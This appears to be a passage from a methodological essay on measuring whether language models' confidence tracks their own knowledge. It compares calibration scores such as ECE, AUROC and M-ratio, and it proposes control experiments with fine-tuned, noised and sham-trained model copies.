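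*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, averaged over multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. It calculates d′ from how often confidence exceeds a cut-off on right and on wrong answers. This looks like the mapping that Cacioli rejected, so the same caution applies to these values.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by changing the questions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a method that turns multiple-choice items into choices between two options before estimating this kind of ratio. However, guessing then succeeds half the time, and a model that can reject one wrong option may still be unable to find the right one among four.

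Cacioli's replacement works with any number of options. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

$H$ is the entropy of whether an answer is right or wrong, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. The score is 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when it fully determines correctness. In Example 1, where damage reduced a copy to guessing, the original scores 0.09 and the copy 0, so the score ranks them correctly where ECE did not. The score adjusts only for how often a model is right, not for how much evidence it had, so a less able copy can score lower even if it uses everything it knows. In Cacioli's main comparison of four models, the score and AUROC gave the same ranking.

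Even for two-choice tasks, the M-ratio doesn't fully remove the influence of ability or of bias, the general tendency towards high or low confidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, reviews earlier work on both. One study found that the M-ratio did not depend on task performance, while Guggenmos found that it did. Two studies found that it depends on average confidence. Rahnev then tested 17 measures on large sets of human data. Many depended strongly on task performance, while dependence on bias was only weak, and he concluded that no measure is perfect.

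He also tested how precisely each measure detects a small change. For a few answers, he lowered confidence by a point if the answer was right and raised it by a point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as they should. When he altered 2% of the answers, the average fall was only 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 answers but 1.04 in batches of 400. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 answers for each M-ratio. A comparison based on 50 questions per topic would miss most changes in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

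### What to report

For the multiple-choice tests that most studies use, four scores together cover the failures described so far: accuracy, ECE, AUROC within each topic, and a score on the answers themselves, such as the full Brier score over all options. AUROC within topics detects an instance that gives every answer the same confidence, and the full Brier score puts instances of different accuracy on the same scale. The M-ratio is also useful when questions offer two choices and accuracy is well above chance.

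The within-topic AUROC needs more data than the other scores. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80. An experimenter who cannot collect several hundred answers per topic should use fewer, broader topics and publish the intervals.

All of these scores depend on accurate grading. Cacioli found that the automatic grader in earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. Correcting the grading raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. Fine-tuning often changes how long a model's answers are, so a grader like this could make a copy look damaged when its answers had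 only become longer. Checking a sample of answers from every copy by hand would reveal the problem.

The sampling temperature also has to stay the same. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three models at seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all, and used the average log probability of an answer's tokens as confidence. AUROC rose with temperature for every model while accuracy fell. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest, and AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857. Cacioli had expected temperature to act like the payoffs in experiments on people, which move the criterion and leave discrimination unchanged.

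The weights were the same throughout, so the model had learned nothing about itself. Discrimination probably improved because a high temperature makes the model pick improbable words, which produces wrong answers that are easy to recognise by their low probability. The grading in that study was similar to the kind Cacioli later corrected. With corrected grades and the information score, discrimination stayed nearly flat for three of four models as accuracy fell. Both results show that discrimination can stay level or improve while the answers get worse, so AUROC without accuracy can make a copy look better than it is, just as ECE can.

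*LLMs as Signal Detectors* also shows why a simple AUROC is safer than a score that assumes particular curves. Cacioli argues that ECE misranks Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct, because Mistral has the worse ECE (0.112 against 0.089) but the higher sensitivity (1.97 against 1.39). However, he calculated sensitivity from fitted curves, and Mistral's estimates fell to around 1.5 when he grouped the confidence values differently. Mistral's AUROC was also lower than Llama's (0.713 against 0.773). Cacioli is right that ECE can misrank models, but this pair is poor evidence for it.

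Models also use very little of the scale when they state their confidence. When Dai and Wang asked six models for a number from 0 to 100, the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A copy whose internal certainty has fallen a little may still reply 100, so an unchanged percentage is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A scale from 0 to 20 gave higher M-ratios for every model, though this result depends on the questionable way of calculating them.

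### Control copies

Scores measure a copy's confidence but not its cause. To find out why confidence changed, an experimenter can build other copies that share one feature with the fine-tuned copy but lack the knowledge it gained.

A sham fine-tune uses the same training procedure as the real one, but without the new knowledge. If its confidence changes as much as the real copy's, the new knowledge is not the cause. Cacioli's quantisation study included similar controls, one copy trained on all subjects and another on geography. In geography, the copy trained on science lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, but the all-subject copy lost 4.3 and the geography copy lost 2.6, so the science copy's loss can't be attributed to concentrating on science alone.

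A sham fine-tune usually keeps most of the model's ability, so it can't show what a large loss of ability does to confidence. To test that, an experimenter can add random numbers to the original model's weights and increase their size until accuracy matches the fine-tuned copy's. This noise contains no information about any topic, so if the noisy copy's ECE improves as much as the fine-tuned copy's, lost ability is enough to explain the improvement. A single draw of noise may happen to hurt one topic more than another, so it is better to make several noisy copies and match accuracy topic by topic where possible.

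A difference between the noisy and fine-tuned copies is harder to interpret than a match. Noise might collapse the output onto one letter while fine-tuning flattens the distribution across letters, and these two kinds of damage affect ECE very differently. Testing a second kind of crude damage, such as extreme compression, would show how much the comparison depends on the way the model is damaged.

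Neither control accounts for the effect of a confident tone. Suppose one copy of the model has learned 500 facts and become more confident about them. A second copy can train on the same questions with fluent false answers, written in the same style and repeated the same number of times. This copy picks up the assertive tone, the familiarity with the names and the habit of giving a single answer, but not the knowledge. If its confidence rises as much as the first copy's, those features are enough to explain the rise. A smaller rise suggests some sensitivity to truth, provided both copies give their trained answers equally often. The false answers should again contradict something else the model knows, though that may make them harder to learn.

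Token probabilities may well fail this test. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli compared the probability that models gave to correct answers with the probability they gave to their own wrong answers. In most conditions, the correct answers had the *lower* probability. The same correct answers were clearly distinguishable from randomly chosen wrong ones, with sensitivities between 1.7 and 3.4. So the models had some information about the truth, but the fluency of their own mistakes hid it. Training on fluent false answers deliberately produces such mistakes.

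The last control needs no further training. The original and the copy each rate their own answers and the other's, with every answer in the same place in the prompt so that the ownership bias described earlier has no effect. If the original rates the copy's answers as low as the copy does, the poor quality is visible in the text, and the copy needs no information about itself to give those ratings. If only the copy rates its answers low, its ratings of the original's answers help to show why, because a copy that now gives low ratings to everything will rate those low too.

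Ratings of finished answers favour whichever instance knows more, so the experimenter should also record each instance's confidence before it sees any answer and check how well that confidence predicts both instances' results. This repeats the crossed design with two closely related instances, so differences in architecture and pretraining can't explain why the copy's confidence fits its own results better.

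### Why a two-way change is better than a pure loss

All these controls work best if the fine-tuned copy has gained knowledge in one topic and lost it in another. General damage should lower both accuracy and confidence in both topics. Training that makes a model bolder should raise confidence in both, and training that makes it hedge should lower it in both. None of these should raise confidence in one topic and lower it in the other. A two-way change can also leave overall accuracy unchanged, which keeps the Brier score on correctness comparable and removes one reason for AUROC to shift.

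Removing knowledge cleanly is difficult, as Shukla and Modi's unlearned models showed. An alternative is to invent facts, divide them at random into two sets, X and Y, and teach X to one copy of a model and Y to another. Each copy then knows one set and lacks the other, and no knowledge has to be removed. Because both copies get the same amount of training, each serves as the other's sham fine-tune.

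The following invented example compares an original model with two copies, one that got better at one topic and worse at the other, and one that was only damaged. The gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over the two topics. It equals the ECE if an instance gives every question in a topic the same confidence.

| | Topic X: accuracy | Topic X: confidence | Topic Y: accuracy | Topic Y: confidence | Mean gap |
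|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Two-way copy | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Damaged copy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the gap would choose the damaged copy. The contrast from the before-and-after design, applied here to whole topics, gives a different picture. For the two-way copy, the contrasts in accuracy and in confidence are

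$$(0.70 - 0.50) - (0.50 - 0.70) = 0.40 \qquad\qquad (0.78 - 0.65) - (0.70 - 0.85) = 0.28$$

Confidence moved in the right direction on both topics, by 70% as much as accuracy did. With 500 questions per topic and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the per-question change, the confidence contrast has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The damaged copy lost 0.15 of accuracy and 0.30 of confidence in each topic, so both of its contrasts are zero. Subtracting 0.30 from each of the original's confidence values would produce the same perfect calibration. The damaged copy is still more confident about Y than about X, by exactly the difference in its accuracy, but the original already had the same gap in confidence. This doesn't prove that the damaged copy lacks self-knowledge. Accuracy fell equally in both topics, so there was no difference in the losses for its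 confidence to reflect, and an experiment with a uniform loss can't show whether the copy has self-knowledge.

Of the 0.28, 0.20 comes from the original's greater confidence about Y and only 0.08 from the copy's greater confidence about X, although the copy is 0.20 more accurate on X. Both parts are positive, so shifting or stretching one scale of difficulty can't explain the result. But the copy is still overconfident about Y, which it has lost, with 0.70 confidence and 0.50 accuracy.

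The contrast also doesn't show that the copy knows *which* facts it gained, because it could have become more confident about everything in X. To test this, the experimenter would teach a random half of the facts in X, compare the copy's confidence on the taught and untaught facts, and check whether its AUROC within X is better than chance.

### Lucky guesses after damage

The example compares whole topics because, after pure damage, the questions that only the copy answers correctly are mostly ones it got right by chance. Suppose topic X has 1,000 questions with four options each, and both instances guess evenly among the options when they can't answer. If the original's accuracy is 0.50, it can answer 333 questions and guesses on the other 667. If the damaged copy's accuracy is 0.35, it can answer 133.

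If damage only removes knowledge, the copy knows nothing that the original doesn't. Yet on the 667 questions that both must guess, the original will be wrong and the copy right about 125 times (667 × ¾ × ¼). Sorting questions by a single answer from each instance would therefore put about 125 questions in the "gained" group, all of them lucky guesses. The "lost" group would contain about 275 questions, including about 125 that the original had only guessed correctly.

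Repeated sampling removes most of these false gains. In the study by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, each instance answers every question five times and has to be right at least three times. A guesser passes on about 10% of questions under this rule, and the false gains fall from 125 to about 62. Requiring four right answers out of five cuts the false gains to about 10. The experimenter should shuffle the options between attempts, because an instance that always picks the letter B would otherwise repeat the same lucky guess five times. Shuffling won't help if the instance has settled on the content of an option for no good reason, because its consistency then looks the same as knowledge.

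### Reading the results

Published studies have used some of these precautions. Cacioli trained matched copies on other topics, Xiao and colleagues asked separately trained models to judge one another's answers, and both Kadavath and colleagues and Yang and colleagues sampled repeatedly. The other controls are proposals to address the problems above and don't come from those studies: the weight-noise copy, the copy trained on false answers, the exchange of ratings between an original and its damaged copy, and the full two-way experiment that combines all these controls.

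The table assumes that the grading, the prompt and the temperature are the same for every instance.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| ECE improves, accuracy falls, and AUROC within topics falls to about 0.5 | Confidence has flattened; the better ECE is no evidence of self-knowledge |
| ECE improves, and confidence and accuracy each fall equally in both topics | A uniform drop in confidence has offset earlier overconfidence; the test cannot show whether confidence follows ability |
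| AUROC rises over the whole test but not within topics | Damage is concentrated in some topics |
| AUROC falls but the M-ratio stays the same, on a two-choice task well above chance | The copy has less evidence but uses it about as well as before |
| The sham fine-tune shows the same change in confidence | The training procedure is enough to explain the change |
| A weight-noise copy of equal accuracy shows the same change in confidence | Lost ability is enough to explain the change |
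| Confidence rises as much after training on false answers as on true ones | Confidence follows tone, familiarity or output consistency, not truth |
| The original's confidence, recorded before any answer, predicts the copy's results as well as the copy's own does | Shared difficulty is enough to explain how well the copy's confidence works |
| Confidence rises in the topic that gained knowledge and falls in the one that lost it, both parts of the contrast are positive, and no control copy shows this pattern | Confidence follows this instance's ability, at least by topic |
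| The same, and confidence also rises more on taught than on untaught facts within a topic | Confidence depends on which facts this instance has learned |
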